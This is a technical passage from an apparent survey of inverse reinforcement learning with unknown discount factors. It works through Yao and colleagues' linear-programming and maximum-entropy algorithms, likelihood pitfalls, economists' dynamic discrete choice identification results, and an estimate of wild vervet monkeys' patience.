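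1. Choose some lists of discount factors at random and calculate their scores.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to the scores. This is a statistical model that predicts the score of every untried list and gives an uncertainty for each prediction.
3. Pick the next list with an acquisition function, a formula that favours lists with a high predicted score or a large uncertainty.
4. Calculate the score of that list by linear programming, update the model, and go back to step 3.
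5. When the allowed number of rounds is used up, return the reward and the discount factors with the highest score found.

In all three test environments, Bayesian optimisation matched the best score from a grid search within 100 rounds, using about a ten-thousandth of the evaluations that the grid needs. This saving matters more as experts are added, since each one multiplies the size of the grid by about a hundred. But Bayesian optimisation tends to become less reliable as the number of unknowns grows, and Yao and colleagues tested it only with three experts.

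Reaching the maximum means that the search did its job. It doesn't mean that the discount factors at the maximum are the experts' own.

### Two gridworlds

The other two test environments are gridworlds, in which the experts make choices in many different squares.

In the big-small environment, the bottom left corner gives a reward of 2 and the bottom right corner a reward of 20. Reaching either one ends the process. Every other step gives a reward of -2. The expert can start from any other square and can move right, down, left or up. Moves always succeed, except that an expert who walks into a wall stays put.

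Suppose an expert stands one step from the small reward and two steps from the large one. The small reward is worth 2, and the large one is worth −2 + 20γ, so the expert prefers the large one when γ is above 0.2. If the large reward is four steps away, it is worth

−2 − 2γ − 2γ² + 20γ³

which exceeds 2 when γ is above about 0.68. These are the two points at which the published policies switch. The least patient of the three experts goes to the nearest reward whatever its size, the most patient goes to the large one however far away it is, and the third goes to the large one only from some of the squares where the small one is nearer.

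Yao and colleagues give a range for the most patient expert that starts at 0.87 instead of 0.68. The switching points of 0.2 and 0.68 fit a grid whose two bottom corners are three steps apart, and such a grid has no switching point at 0.87.

In the cliff environment, experts trade off speed against danger. The top row is a cliff, and falling off it carries a penalty of 10 and ends the process. One square at the upper right gives a reward of 20. Each step carries a penalty of 2 near the cliff and 1 further away, and a move goes in the intended direction 90 per cent of the time and in a random other direction otherwise. The least patient expert keeps away from the edge, while the most patient one walks along it, accepting the larger step penalties and the risk of a fall to reach the reward.

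An expert with a small discount factor avoids the risk because it hardly values a reward several steps away, so the reward does little to offset the danger of falling on the next step. This may seem backwards, since people often think of risk-taking as impatient.

### What the algorithm recovered

The table gives the range of discount factors for which each expert's policy is optimal under the true reward, the discount factors the algorithm learned, and the average generalisation error with its standard deviation. Yao and colleagues measured the error over 100 new environments, as they did for the four-state environment with two experts. In the gridworlds, they varied the probability that a move goes in the intended direction, drawing it at random between 0 and 1.

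| Environment | True ranges | Learned discount factors | Generalisation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-state | 0–0.43, 0.43–0.88, 0.88–1 | 0, 0.35, 1 | 0.009 ± 0.040 |
| Big-small | 0–0.2, 0.2–0.68, 0.87–1 | 0.38, 0.74, 1 | 0.039 ± 0.117 |
| Cliff | 0.06–0.28, 0.28–0.52, 0.52–0.95 | 0.04, 0.44, 0.84 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |

The algorithm ranked the experts correctly by patience in every environment. The linear programmes don't require this, but one can stretch or shift all the discount factors together and adjust the reward to match, as in the decision with the corridor, without changing their order. Yao and colleagues conclude that the learned discount factors can show which experts care more about short-term outcomes.

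The values themselves are much less reliable. Four of the nine lie outside the true range: 0.35 in the four-state environment, 0.38 and 0.74 in the big-small environment, and 0.04 in the cliff environment, which is only just outside.

A discount factor outside its true range can still fit the learned reward, because the range over which each action is best depends on the reward. In the four-state environment, the learned reward makes a1 the best action for discount factors from about 0.16 to 0.88, which includes 0.35. Under the true reward, however, an expert with γ = 0.35 would take a0. A researcher who learned discount factors from one task and used them in another task with a known reward could therefore predict the wrong behaviour, even if the algorithm had explained all of the expert's choices in the first task.

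The learned rewards did better. In the big-small environment, the algorithm gave a small reward to the bottom left corner and a large one to the bottom right. In the cliff environment, it gave large penalties to the top row and a large reward to the correct square at the upper right. In the four-state environment, the error was 0.009, less than a twentieth of the error from adding up the leads.

The error can't be negative in this environment, so a standard deviation of 0.040, more than four times the average, means that the learned reward caused almost no loss in most of the new environments and a much larger loss in a few. A bad case is easy to construct. If all three actions always succeed and γ is 0.1, the true values of a0, a1 and a2 are 10, 7 and 8. The learned reward makes them 10, 9.83 and 11, so the agent takes a2 and loses 20 per cent.

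The figure for the big-small environment is harder to interpret. The error is the lost value divided by the value of the best policy, and with a penalty of 2 per step, even the best policy can have a negative value if the agent is impatient or can't control where it goes. Any loss then counts as a negative error and can cancel out losses elsewhere. The cliff environment has the same penalty, but its errors have a standard deviation of zero, so they can't be cancelling out. To the precision reported, the learned reward led to a policy as good as the best one in all 100 cliff environments.

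These results show that a reward can be wrong in detail and still be useful. An agent that knows which corner has the large reward, or where the cliff is, will usually make the right choice without knowing the exact amounts. The new environments changed only how reliably the agent could move and its discount factor. The states and the layout of rewards stayed the same, so the results are little evidence of what would happen if the rewards were in different places.

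### Where the algorithm can be used

The algorithm needs a finite list of states because each state has its own set of inequalities. If a state includes a continuous measurement, such as a patient's blood pressure, there are infinitely many states. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* includes a version for infinite state spaces, which describes the reward as a weighted sum of chosen features, and another that uses a limited number of observed sequences. Yao and colleagues did not extend either version to several experts, and used a different method for continuous problems.

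MPLP-IRL also needs the transition dynamics, since the leads depend on where the rejected actions would have led. An observer who only watches good decisions may have little evidence about where those actions lead. If a hospital's doctors never take a certain kind of patient off the ventilator early, its records can't show what would happen if they did. Arora and Doshi's (2018) survey of inverse reinforcement learning covers extensions to an incomplete model of the environment, but MPLP-IRL isn't one of them.

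The requirement that no lead may be negative makes the method sensitive to mistakes. Suppose one expert in the four-state environment takes a0 on some days and a1 on others. If both actions are optimal, they must be exactly tied, which happens under the true reward only when γ is about 0.432. An inconsistent expert would therefore look like one with that discount factor. In a larger environment, a single mistake adds an inequality that the reward must satisfy as strictly as all the others.

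Zhu and colleagues faced a similar problem with experts who pursue a series of subgoals. An animal that runs to one place for food and then another for water may choose different actions in the same spot, and no single reward on places makes all of its choices strictly best. The programme for one expert is then likely to return zero everywhere. They therefore cut the recorded behaviour into stretches, each with one subgoal, and learn a separate reward for each using only the states visited in that stretch. This requires the observer to know or estimate when the subgoal changed. Unknown discount factors would add to the difficulty, because a change in either subgoal or patience can make an expert turn away from a distant reward.

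Yao and colleagues do not claim that MPLP-IRL finds the true reward or discount factors, even with perfect experts, known dynamics and a complete search. They note that for such experts it is hard even to find all the discount factors for which a given policy is optimal. More experts can help by adding inequalities, but an environment with finitely many states and actions has only finitely many deterministic policies. Once the observer has seen every policy that is optimal for some discount factor, further experts add no new information.

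## A maximum entropy algorithm for experts who choose partly at random

An expert who usually, but not always, takes the best action would violate the inequalities of the linear programme. Yao and colleagues therefore built a second algorithm, MPMCE-IRL (multi-planning-horizon maximum causal entropy IRL), for entropy-regularised experts. It extends a method that Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced between 2008 and 2010. Many current ways of learning rewards from demonstrations are based on that method, according to *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025).

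Ziebart's method also needs a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes Ng and Russell's rule as requiring the expert's behaviour to beat every alternative by a margin. Ziebart's rule matches what the expert does on average and otherwise assumes as much randomness as possible.

### Matching where the expert goes

The method summarises behaviour by visitation counts. The count μ(s, a) is the expected number of times the expert takes action a in state s, with a visit after t steps counted as γᵗ instead of 1. The count for a state, μ(s), is the sum of μ(s, a) over all actions.

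Take the patient expert in the two rooms, who has γ = 0.9, gets a reward of 1 for each step in room B, and chooses B about 71 per cent of the time from either room. If this expert starts in room A, the count for B is

0.711 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 0.711 × 9 = 6.40

and the count for A is 3.60. The two always add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10.

When there are too many states to list, the observer describes each state s by a few features φ(s), such as a car's speed and its distance from the car ahead. The observer assumes that the reward is a weighted sum θ·φ(s) with unknown weights θ. The feature count f is the sum of μ(s)φ(s) over all states, so an expert's expected discounted reward is θ·f. Any policy with the same feature count as the expert therefore has the same expected discounted reward, whatever the weights are.

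Many policies can have the same feature count. Maximum causal entropy IRL picks the most random of them by maximising

Σ −μ(s, a) log π(a | s), summed over all states and actions

under three restrictions:

- the policy's feature count must equal the expert's;
- no visitation count may be negative;
- for every state s′, μ(s′) = ρ(s′) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) μ(s, a), where ρ(s′) is the probability of starting in s′.

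The last restriction, called a flow constraint, requires that every visit to a state either occur at the start or follow a transition from the state at the previous step. "Causal" means that the policy can depend only on what has happened so far.

Suppose the only feature in the two-room example is being in room B. A policy that always leaves A and stays in B about 55 per cent of the time has the required count of 6.40 and a total discounted entropy of about 4.4. The expert's own policy, which chooses B 71 per cent of the time from both rooms, has the same count and an entropy of about 6.0. No other policy with this count has higher entropy, so the method returns the expert's policy.

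The reward weights θ are the Lagrange multipliers for the constraint that the policy match the expert's feature counts. The constraint can be replaced by adding the policy's feature counts, weighted by θ, to the entropy being maximised. With the right θ, the resulting policy still matches the expert's counts. It is also the policy of an entropy-regularised expert with reward θ·φ(s) and a temperature of 1. In the two rooms, the right weight for being in B is 1, which is the true reward.

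### The same answer from maximum likelihood

A statistician would approach the problem differently and look for the reward under which the observed choices are most probable. Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, proved that the two approaches are equivalent when the discount factor is known and the reward is a weighted sum of features. Their likelihood is

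L(θ) = E[ Σ γᵗ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) ], summed over all steps t

where the average is over the expert's behaviour and π_θ is the softmax policy for the weights θ.

The factor γᵗ makes early decisions count more than late ones, which is unusual, since statisticians normally give every observation the same weight. It is there because it simplifies the sum. On average, the log-probability of a choice equals the reward now, plus γ times the value of the next state, minus the value of the current state. When we multiply by γᵗ and add up the steps, each value cancels against the one before it, leaving only the first:

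L(θ) = θ·f − V_θ(start)

Here f is the expert's feature count and V_θ(start) is the value of the starting state for an entropy-regularised expert with weights θ. The first term is linear in θ. The second is convex in θ because it is the best value any policy can reach, so subtracting it gives a concave function. Any local maximum of a concave function is also a global maximum, so gradient ascent will find it.

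The slope of L is the expert's feature count minus the learned policy's. If we guess that being in B is worth 0.5, the learned policy chooses B 61 per cent of the time and has a count of 5.50. That is 0.90 below the expert's, so we should raise the guess. The slope reaches zero at a reward of 1, where the counts match.

The maximum entropy problem and the likelihood problem are Lagrangian duals, which means that one looks for the best policy under the constraints and the other for the prices that enforce them. Zeng and colleagues proved strong duality, meaning that neither loses anything by comparison with the other. (Their theorem equates the highest likelihood with the highest entropy. By their own proof, one is minus the other.)

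Earlier algorithms recomputed the best policy from scratch after every change to the reward. Zeng and colleagues instead alternate one step of improving the policy with one step of adjusting the reward, using sampled sequences of behaviour. They prove that the number of steps needed to bring the average squared slope below ε grows no faster than 1/ε². The algorithm also accepts rewards that aren't weighted sums of features, such as neural networks, but then a point with zero slope may not be the maximum.

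### Why unknown discount factors break the equivalence

The natural extension to several experts is to maximise the sum of their entropies over the policies and discount factors, while requiring each learned policy to match its own expert's feature count. Yao and colleagues show that maximising the likelihood is no longer a valid substitute for solving this problem. The flow constraints now multiply an unknown discount factor by unknown visitation counts, so the problem isn't concave.

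Their Theorem 2 compares three numbers. Let H\* be the highest total entropy under the constraints, G\* the best value of the dual problem, and L\* the highest likelihood. Then

G\* ≥ H\* ≥ −L\*

With known discount factors, all three are equal. To show that this fails when the discount factors are unknown, Yao and colleagues suppose that some reward and list of discount factors reproduce every expert's policy. They then raise one expert's discount factor and keep the reward fixed. The dual objective contains two terms for that expert. One is the amount by which the expert's policy now falls short of the best policy, which can't be negative. The other is the entropy of the expert's policy, which rises because later randomness counts for more. The objective therefore increases, so the correct discount factors don't maximize it, and strong duality fails.

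According to Proposition 1, the reward and discount factors with the highest likelihood may not reproduce the experts' policies. This is surprising because a correct model normally makes the data as probable as possible on average.

This happens because of the weights. Yao and colleagues write them simply as γᵗ in their main formula, but their proof uses each expert's own discount factor, which the algorithm is trying to learn. The algorithm can therefore raise the likelihood by changing how much each decision counts, without predicting any decision better.

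Suppose that an expert with γ = 0.9 makes choices with an entropy of 0.5 at every step. A perfect model has an average log-probability of −0.5 per decision, so the total is −0.5/(1 − 0.9) = −5. If the assumed discount factor falls to 0.89, the weights add up to about 9.09 instead of 10, and that change alone raises the total to −4.55. The predictions also get slightly worse, but because they were best when the model was correct, the loss from a small reduction in the discount factor is proportional to the square of the reduction. The gain from the weights is proportional to the reduction itself, so it is larger than the loss when the reduction is small enough.

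In the two rooms, the pull goes all the way. Assume that the observer already knows the reward of 1 for being in B and needs only the patient expert's discount factor:

| Assumed γ | Predicted chance of choosing B | Average log-probability per decision | Likelihood with weights γᵗ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (true) | 71% | −0.601 | −6.01 |
| 0.89 | 71% | −0.601 | −5.47 |
| 0.5 | 62% | −0.619 | −1.24 |
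| 0 | 50% | −0.693 | −0.69 |

The likelihood is highest at γ = 0, where the model predicts that the expert chooses each action with equal probability. The average log-probability, which gives every decision the same weight, is highest at the true γ.

The proof in the appendix has a sign error. Its goal is to show that the slope of the likelihood with respect to the discount factor is at most zero when the model reproduces the experts, but its conclusion is that the slope is at least zero. The example shows that the first is correct. The error is in the formula for the Q-function, which adds the sum of π log π, which is minus the entropy, instead of the entropy. Proposition 1 still holds, because a slope of either sign means that the correct solution isn't a peak. But the sign determines whether experts look more or less patient than they are, and with the correct sign, this likelihood makes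 them look less patient.

### A likelihood with fixed weights

The problem disappears if the weights don't depend on the discount factors being learned. Let w_k(s) be any fixed positive weight on expert k's decisions in state s, and write π̂_k for the policy that a proposed reward and discount factor predict. The likelihood becomes

Σ w_k(s) Σ π_k(a | s) log π̂_k(a | s)

where the outer sum runs over experts and states and the inner sum over actions. For each expert and state, the inner sum is highest when the predicted probabilities equal the observed ones. A reward and list of discount factors that reproduce every policy therefore make every term as large as it can be. Nothing else does, so the combinations with the highest likelihood are exactly the feasible set. Counting every observed decision once is one way to choose the weights, provided that the data include every state.

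This doesn't make the rewards or discount factors easier to identify. In the decision with the corridor, the true account and the rival account both reproduce the three experts' choices, so both have the highest possible likelihood. Their average doesn't reproduce the choices, so its likelihood is lower. A concave function can't dip between two of its highest points, so the likelihood isn't concave in the reward and discount factors together.

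However, it can still be concave in the reward for any fixed list of discount factors. Suppose the weight on step t is gᵗ, where g is a fixed number below 1 and at least as large as every discount factor on the list. The values no longer cancel completely, but those that remain all have a minus sign. Each value is convex in the reward, so their contribution is concave.

An observer could therefore set g to 0.99, find the best reward for each list of discount factors up to 0.99, and search for the list with the highest likelihood. The highest possible likelihood is known in advance from the randomness of the experts' choices, so the gap between it and a list's likelihood would measure how badly the best reward for that list fits. Yao and colleagues didn't try this and kept entropy as the objective.

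### How MPMCE-IRL works

MPMCE-IRL has the same outer search as the linear programming algorithm, which tries lists of discount factors and uses Bayesian optimisation to pick the next one. For each list, it goes through these steps:

1. Find a single set of reward weights θ for all the experts by solving the dual problem with the algorithm of Zeng and colleagues.
2. For each expert, subtract the expert's feature count from that of the learned policy, multiply by θ, and add up the results. This is the duality gap.
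3. If the gap is within a chosen tolerance, score the list by the total discounted entropy of the learned policies.
4. Otherwise, give the list a negative score equal to minus the size of the gap.

Entropy is never negative, so any list that passes scores higher than any list that fails. Among lists that fail, a smaller gap gives a higher score, which guides the search towards lists that might pass. The algorithm returns the highest-scoring list and its reward.

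The gap test replaces the rank test on the linear system Φx = b. By Corollary 1, the problem for a fixed list of discount factors is feasible exactly when some reward reproduces all the experts' policies, and the best solution is then the experts' own visitation counts. The score of a list that passes the gap test exactly therefore depends only on the experts' behaviour and the discount factors.

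Corollary 1 holds once we add the requirement that the experts share a reward, which the constraints don't impose. The experts' own visitation counts satisfy the constraints for every list of discount factors, and every list would fit if each expert could have a separate reward. Yao and colleagues impose the shared reward only in the dual problem, where they require the same θ for every expert.

The published formula for the gap has a related weakness, because gaps of opposite sign can cancel. At the best shared reward, the slope of the total likelihood is zero, so the differences between learned and expert feature counts sum to zero across the experts, even when no single expert's count matches. This holds as long as the reward and the feature counts refer to the same states.

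For example, let the impatient expert in the two rooms have a true discount factor of 0.5, and suppose that the observer tries 0.9 and 0.8 for the two experts, both starting in A. The best shared reward for being in B is then about 0.887:

| Expert | Observed chance of choosing B | Predicted chance | Expert's count for B | Learned count for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 71% | 69% | 6.40 | 6.21 |
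| Impatient | 62% | 67% | 2.49 | 2.68 |

One learned count is 0.19 too low and the other is 0.19 too high, so the errors cancel, the duality gap is zero, and this wrong list passes the check. Comparing each expert's counts separately would reveal the error.

The test Yao and colleagues actually ran probably rejected some lists, either because their code differs from the formula or because the inner search stopped early. If every list had passed, the entropy score would have pushed all the discount factors towards 1, and the published results don't show that.

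### What it recovered

Yao and colleagues tested the algorithm in the same three environments as MPLP-IRL, with three entropy-regularised experts in each. They measured the generalisation error in the same way:

| Environment | True discount factors | Learned discount factors | Generalisation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-state | 0.3, 0.5, 0.95 | 0.53, 0.82, 0.98 | 0.21 ± 0.25 |
| Big-small | 0 or 0.1, 0.45, 0.9 | 0.30, 0.62, 0.98 | 0.040 ± 0.065 |
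| Cliff | 0, 0.2, 0.52 | 0, 0.31, 0.55 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |

The appendix gives two values for the least patient expert in the big-small environment, 0.1 in the description of the environment and 0 in the table of results. The learned value of 0.30 is too high either way.

Like MPLP-IRL, the algorithm ranked the experts correctly by patience in every test environment and learned rewards with the right structure in both gridworlds.

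The algorithm did much worse in the four-state environment. It correctly learned a larger reward for s2 than for s1, but Yao and colleagues report that it failed to learn the reward for s0, and they attribute the high error to this failure.

The error of 0.21 is about the same as the 0.213 from simply adding up the experts' leads, and far above MPLP-IRL's 0.009. The comparison with MPLP-IRL isn't quite fair, because its experts always took the best action. Still, the experts' random choices should have provided more information about the reward, but they didn't lead to a better estimate of it here.

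### Why the learned discount factors are too high

Eight of the nine learned discount factors are above the true ones, and the ninth is 0 in both columns. Yao and colleagues don't comment on this. The entropy score may explain it, though this is an inference they didn't test. Each decision adds γᵗ times its entropy to the score, so when several lists pass the test, those with larger discount factors tend to score higher.

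The two rooms show how strong this preference can be. Suppose that the reward depends only on which room the experts are in. The experts' log-odds of choosing B are 0.9 and 0.5, and each equals the expert's discount factor times the reward for being in B. Any list in which the first discount factor is 1.8 times the second therefore fits exactly:

| Discount factors | Reward for being in B | Total entropy score |
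|---|---|---|
| 0.45 and 0.25 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 and 0.5 (true) | 1 | 7.3 |
| 0.99 and 0.55 | 0.91 | 61.6 |

As the first discount factor approaches 1, the score grows without limit, so no list of discount factors is best. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that MPMCE-IRL has no attainable optimum if every list is feasible.

The preference matters only if more than one list passes the test. Several lists can pass because they all fit exactly, as here, or because the test tolerates small errors. Yao and colleagues warn that because they require feature counts to match only within a threshold, more lists pass in practice than Corollary 1 suggests.

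The four-state results appear to show the effect of the tolerance, since the algorithm accepted a list of discount factors that doesn't fit the three experts exactly, whether the process ends at s3 or s3 loops back to itself. If the process ends at s3, any list that fits exactly must have the same ratio between its gaps as the true discount factors. The true gaps are 0.2 and 0.45, so the second is more than twice the first, but the learned gaps are 0.29 and 0.16. If s3 loops back to itself, then at a temperature of 1 the learned discount factors of 0.53 and 0.82 for the first two experts would require about 1.46 for the third, which is impossible.

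In the looping version, that list of learned discount factors also has a much higher entropy score, about 60 compared with about 23 for the true ones. Once the experts reach s3, the three actions have identical effects, so the experts pick among them evenly, which adds the maximum entropy at every later step. Most of the increase comes from the patient expert's decisions in s3, which give no information about the reward.

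Other explanations are possible. A true discount factor of 0 can only be overestimated, and those of the most patient experts are already close to 1. The three estimates in each environment also depend on the same reward, so if one is too high, the others are likely to be as well. This makes the nine estimates weaker evidence than nine separate tests. Running the same search with a score that measures only how well each list fits would show whether the entropy is responsible.

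The preference for patience also affects how to interpret the evidence that the search converges. Solving the inner problem for every list on a grid would have taken too long, so Yao and colleagues checked whether the search reached the score of the true reward and discount factors, which it did within 50 rounds. But if false lists can score higher than the true one, reaching its score doesn't mean that the search found the true list or the highest score.

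The cliff environment, where every learned discount factor is within 0.11 of the true value, gives some support to Yao and colleagues' view that enough experts make the reward and the discount factors identifiable. The four-state environment gives reason to doubt it, especially since all these tests used exact expert policies in small environments. The algorithm's main advantage over linear programming is that it can in principle handle continuous states, but none of the three environments has any.

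### Learning how far ahead people look

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) also learn a reward together with a measure of foresight, but they fix the discount factor γ at 0.99 and vary the planning depth, the number of steps over which a policy adds up rewards explicitly. They also let the depth change from moment to moment, because people may, for example, plan less far ahead under time pressure.

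Their method, SC-AIRL, builds on adversarial IRL. That approach trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's actions from those of a learned policy, derives the reward from the classifier, and trains the policy on this reward until its actions are hard to tell from the expert's. SC-AIRL trains several policies on one shared reward, each with its own depth. Each policy has a critic, a learned estimate of the value beyond its depth. After training, the method freezes the policies and fits a router, which assigns a probability to each depth in each state so that the mixture of policies predicts people's actions as well as possible.

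The depth is harder to interpret than a discount factor. An expert with a small discount factor cares less about later rewards. In SC-AIRL, the critic estimates those rewards, and a perfect critic would give policies of every depth the same expected learning signal. Depth has an effect because each critic learns from limited data, so a policy with a short depth relies more on an imperfect estimate. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this role of the critic, and report that the fitted policies do behave differently.

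They tested the method on people, using data from 52 participants who crossed a simulated road and 47 who overtook cars on a simulated highway. The depths ranged from 2 to 10 steps in the first task and from 12 to 24 in the second, where 24 steps last 4.8 seconds. The table shows how often each method's most probable action was the one the participant took, in episodes kept out of training:

| Method | Road crossing | Highway |
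|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial IRL | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One fixed depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Mixture of depths, fixed within each episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| SC-AIRL | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Direct imitation, without a reward | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Letting the depth vary by state improved results by three to four percentage points over a mixture that stayed fixed within each episode. In the road-crossing task, using a single limited depth gave most of the improvement over standard adversarial IRL. Direct imitation predicted actions best, but it doesn't produce a reward.

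Nobody knows the participants' true rewards, so Kim and colleagues couldn't measure how accurately SC-AIRL recovers them. Instead, they compared its rewards with those of standard adversarial IRL and found average correlations of about 0.75 in the road-crossing task and 0.86 in the highway task. This is close to the agreement between repeated runs of the same method. The two methods therefore learn similar rewards, but they could both be wrong in the same way.

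The link between depth and personality is tentative. Participants whose inferred depth varied more reported less anxiety, with a correlation of −0.295, but the correlation weakened to −0.225 and was no longer statistically significant after controlling for their scores in the task. On the highway, more impulsive participants showed a larger increase in depth when they were close to the car ahead. However, this change was only weakly reproducible when Kim and colleagues retrained the model from a different random start, with reliability between 0.17 and 0.28.

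## Estimating patience from economic and animal behaviour

Economists who estimate patience from people's choices face the same problem as an observer of a single expert, because almost any discount factor can fit those choices if the reward is free to vary. Their standard model, dynamic discrete choice, closely matches the model of an entropy-regularised expert, so their solutions also apply to inverse reinforcement learning.

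### The economist's noisy expert

In a dynamic discrete choice model, a person repeatedly picks one of a few options, such as keeping or replacing a bus engine. The reward for each option has two parts. The first, r(s, a), depends on the state, which the researcher can see. The second is a random shock that the person sees before choosing but the researcher never sees. The person always takes the best option given the shocks, so the choices look random only to the researcher.

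If the shocks are independent and follow a type-1 extreme value distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail), the researcher sees softmax choices with a temperature of 1. The person's expected value before seeing the shocks is log Σ exp(Q(s, a)), which is also the value function of an entropy-regularised expert at that temperature. The researcher therefore can't tell from choices whether someone enjoys being unpredictable or is responding to circumstances the researcher did not observe.

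Researchers also have to assume a distribution for the shocks, because they can't infer it from choices. Abbring and Daljord review results by Magnac and Thesmar and by Norets and Tang on how much this assumption matters. Even if the researcher knows the mathematical form of the reward, allowing other distributions can turn one possible discount factor into a range. With almost no restrictions on the distribution, every discount factor from 0 up to 1 fits the choices.

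### One reward for every discount factor

John Rust in 1994, and Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar in 2002, proved that choices alone do not reveal the discount factor. Economists usually start by setting the reward for one option, here called option 0, to zero in every state. The softmax formula then gives

V(s) = Q(s, 0) − log π(0 | s)

Let m(s) stand for −log π(0 | s). This is how much the person gains, on average, from being free to choose something other than option 0. Since option 0 brings no reward, Q(s, 0) is just the discounted value of the next state. Substituting this repeatedly gives

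V(s) = m(s) + γ E[m(s₁)] + γ² E[m(s₂)] + …

where s₁, s₂ and so on are the states that follow if the person keeps taking option 0. The researcher can estimate everything here except γ. For any γ, the reward for another option a is therefore

r(s, a) = log[ π(a | s) / π(0 | s) ] − γ D(s)

where D(s) is the expected value of the next state after option a minus its expected value after option 0.

Cao and colleagues' theorem leaves the discount factor γ and one number per state undetermined. Fixing the reward for option 0 determines the number for each state but not γ, so exactly one reward fits each discount factor.

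Researchers often assume a plausible discount factor, such as 0.95. Abbring and Daljord object that such values often lack an economic justification, and point to evidence that discount factors vary a lot between populations and kinds of decision. Assuming that option 0 has zero reward can also change predictions about what people would do in new circumstances, even though choices alone can't contradict that assumption.

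### Changing the future but not the present

An exclusion restriction is an assumption that some variable affects a person's future prospects without affecting the reward they get now. Suppose that states s₁ and s₂ differ in this way, so that option a brings the same immediate reward in both. Subtracting one reward formula from the other gives

log-odds in s₁ − log-odds in s₂ = γ [ D(s₁) − D(s₂) ]

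where the log-odds compare option a with option 0. The only unknown is γ, which also appears inside D because future values depend on it. In the decision with the corridor, seeing the same prize at two delays was a restriction of this kind.

Finkelstein and colleagues applied this reasoning to Medicare Part D, the American programme that insures older people's prescription drugs. In their data, patients paid 25 per cent of drug costs while their total spending for the year was between $275 and $2,510, then the full cost up to $5,726. A prescription costs the patient the same at $1,000 of total spending as at $2,400, but at $2,400 it leaves the patient closer to paying full price. A patient who ignores the future would cut back only after passing $2,510, whereas one who plans ahead would start earlier.

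Abbring and Daljord illustrate the calculation with a stylised example of women deciding whether to work. A woman's experience has three levels: novice, learning and seasoned. Each period of work raises it by one level with probability 0.75, unless she is already seasoned, and each period without work lowers it by one level with probability 0.5, unless she is a novice. The reward for working is −0.5 if she is novice or learning and 0.5 if she is seasoned. The reward for not working is 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.8.

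Novices work 44 per cent of the time and learning workers 56 per cent, although both get the same immediate reward. Learning workers have more to gain, because one more promotion would make them seasoned, and they also have experience to lose. Their log-odds of working are 0.49 higher than those of novices. Given the observed choices, the equation predicts a difference of about 0.20 with a discount factor γ of 0.5, and about 0.65 with γ = 0.9. The prediction matches the observed difference only at γ = 0.8, because it rises steadily with γ.

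An observer can estimate people's patience from a variable that changes their future, even if they don't control it. For example, a study of game consoles used variation in the expected quality of future releases, which buyers can't influence. However, Rolland and colleagues proved that exogenous variables of this kind prevent an observer from recovering the whole reward.

### Why several discount factors can remain

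In other cases, the predicted difference rises and then falls as γ increases, so more than one discount factor can fit. This is why both 0.34 and 0.95 fit in the example. The log-odds in its two states differ by 0.04. The gap in future prospects, D(s₁) − D(s₂), is about 0.12 at γ = 0.34 and about 0.04 at γ = 0.95, and multiplying each gap by its discount factor gives 0.04 both times. The person may therefore be giving little weight to a large difference in prospects, as at γ = 0.34, or a lot of weight to a small one, as at γ = 0.95. The immediate reward in both states is about 0.08 if γ = 0.34 and about 0.28 if γ = 0.95.

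Theorem 1 of Abbring and Daljord limits the number of solutions if the log-odds differ between the two states, or if the equation predicts they would differ for someone who cared very slightly about the future. The discount factors that fit are then isolated points, and only finitely many lie below any limit short of 1, such as 0.99. In contrast, the four-state environment of Yao and colleagues had continuous families of solutions.

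Some problems have at most one solution. One example is Rust's study of Harold Zurcher, who managed a fleet of buses, where replacing an engine reset its mileage to zero. If replacement is option 0, the future terms in V(s) are the same in every state, because what follows a replacement does not depend on the old mileage. These terms cancel, leaving γ times a known number on the right side of the equation. The weak point is the exclusion restriction, which requires two different mileages with the same running costs.

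A deadline can have the same effect. In the last period, there is no future to consider, so choices reveal the rewards directly. If the rewards were the same one period earlier, γ is the only new unknown in that period's choices. Cao and colleagues used a deadline to recover the reward when they knew γ, but here the deadline reveals γ as well.

It may also be impossible to infer patience from behaviour. Abbring and Daljord describe firms that decide each period whether to serve a market. If entering and leaving cost nothing, a firm can pick whatever is most profitable now, so patient and impatient firms behave identically.

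A model with an exclusion restriction can conflict with the data, unlike the unrestricted model. If no discount factor solves the equation, the restriction or some other assumption must be wrong. But a false restriction can also yield a believable discount factor, and then the data don't reveal the error. Using several restrictions helps, because the true discount factor must satisfy all of them.

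### How patient are wild monkeys?

Zheng (2023), in *Learning the Discount Factor in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimated the discount factors of wild vervet monkeys using data from an experiment by Arseneau-Robar and colleagues. The experiment had five feeding platforms at the corners of a pentagon with 5-metre sides. Four platforms each held three corn kernels, and the fifth held half a banana in a container. The monkeys could visit the platforms in any order.

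In the model, moving to a platform with food brings a reward of

w₁ × food − w₂ × distance

Banana counts as 1 unit of food and corn as 0.05, because the monkeys had shown a twentyfold preference for banana in earlier tests. The distance is 5 metres to a neighbouring platform and 8.09 metres to any other. The three unknowns are the weights w₁ and w₂ and the discount factor.

Zheng used an early version of maximum entropy IRL, in which a route's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total discounted reward. The algorithm adjusts the weights and γ by gradient ascent to make the observed routes as probable as possible. It raises γ if the monkeys collect more of their reward late in a route than the model predicts.

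This probability is closely related to the likelihood with weights γᵗ that misled the observer in the two rooms. Zheng shows that, with a fixed starting state and moves that always succeed, the two differ only by a rescaling that makes the probabilities of all routes add up to 1. With this rescaling, a smaller discount factor can no longer raise the likelihood just by giving later decisions less weight.

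However, γ now has a second effect. In one of the thesis's examples, γ is 0.1 and an agent has two moves in which to collect a reward of 1. It can collect the reward at once, wander and then collect it, or wander twice:

| Route | Discounted reward | Whole-route model | Step-by-step softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect at once | 1 | 56% | 71% |
| Wander, then collect | 0.1 | 23% | 21% |
| Wander twice | 0 | 21% | 9% |

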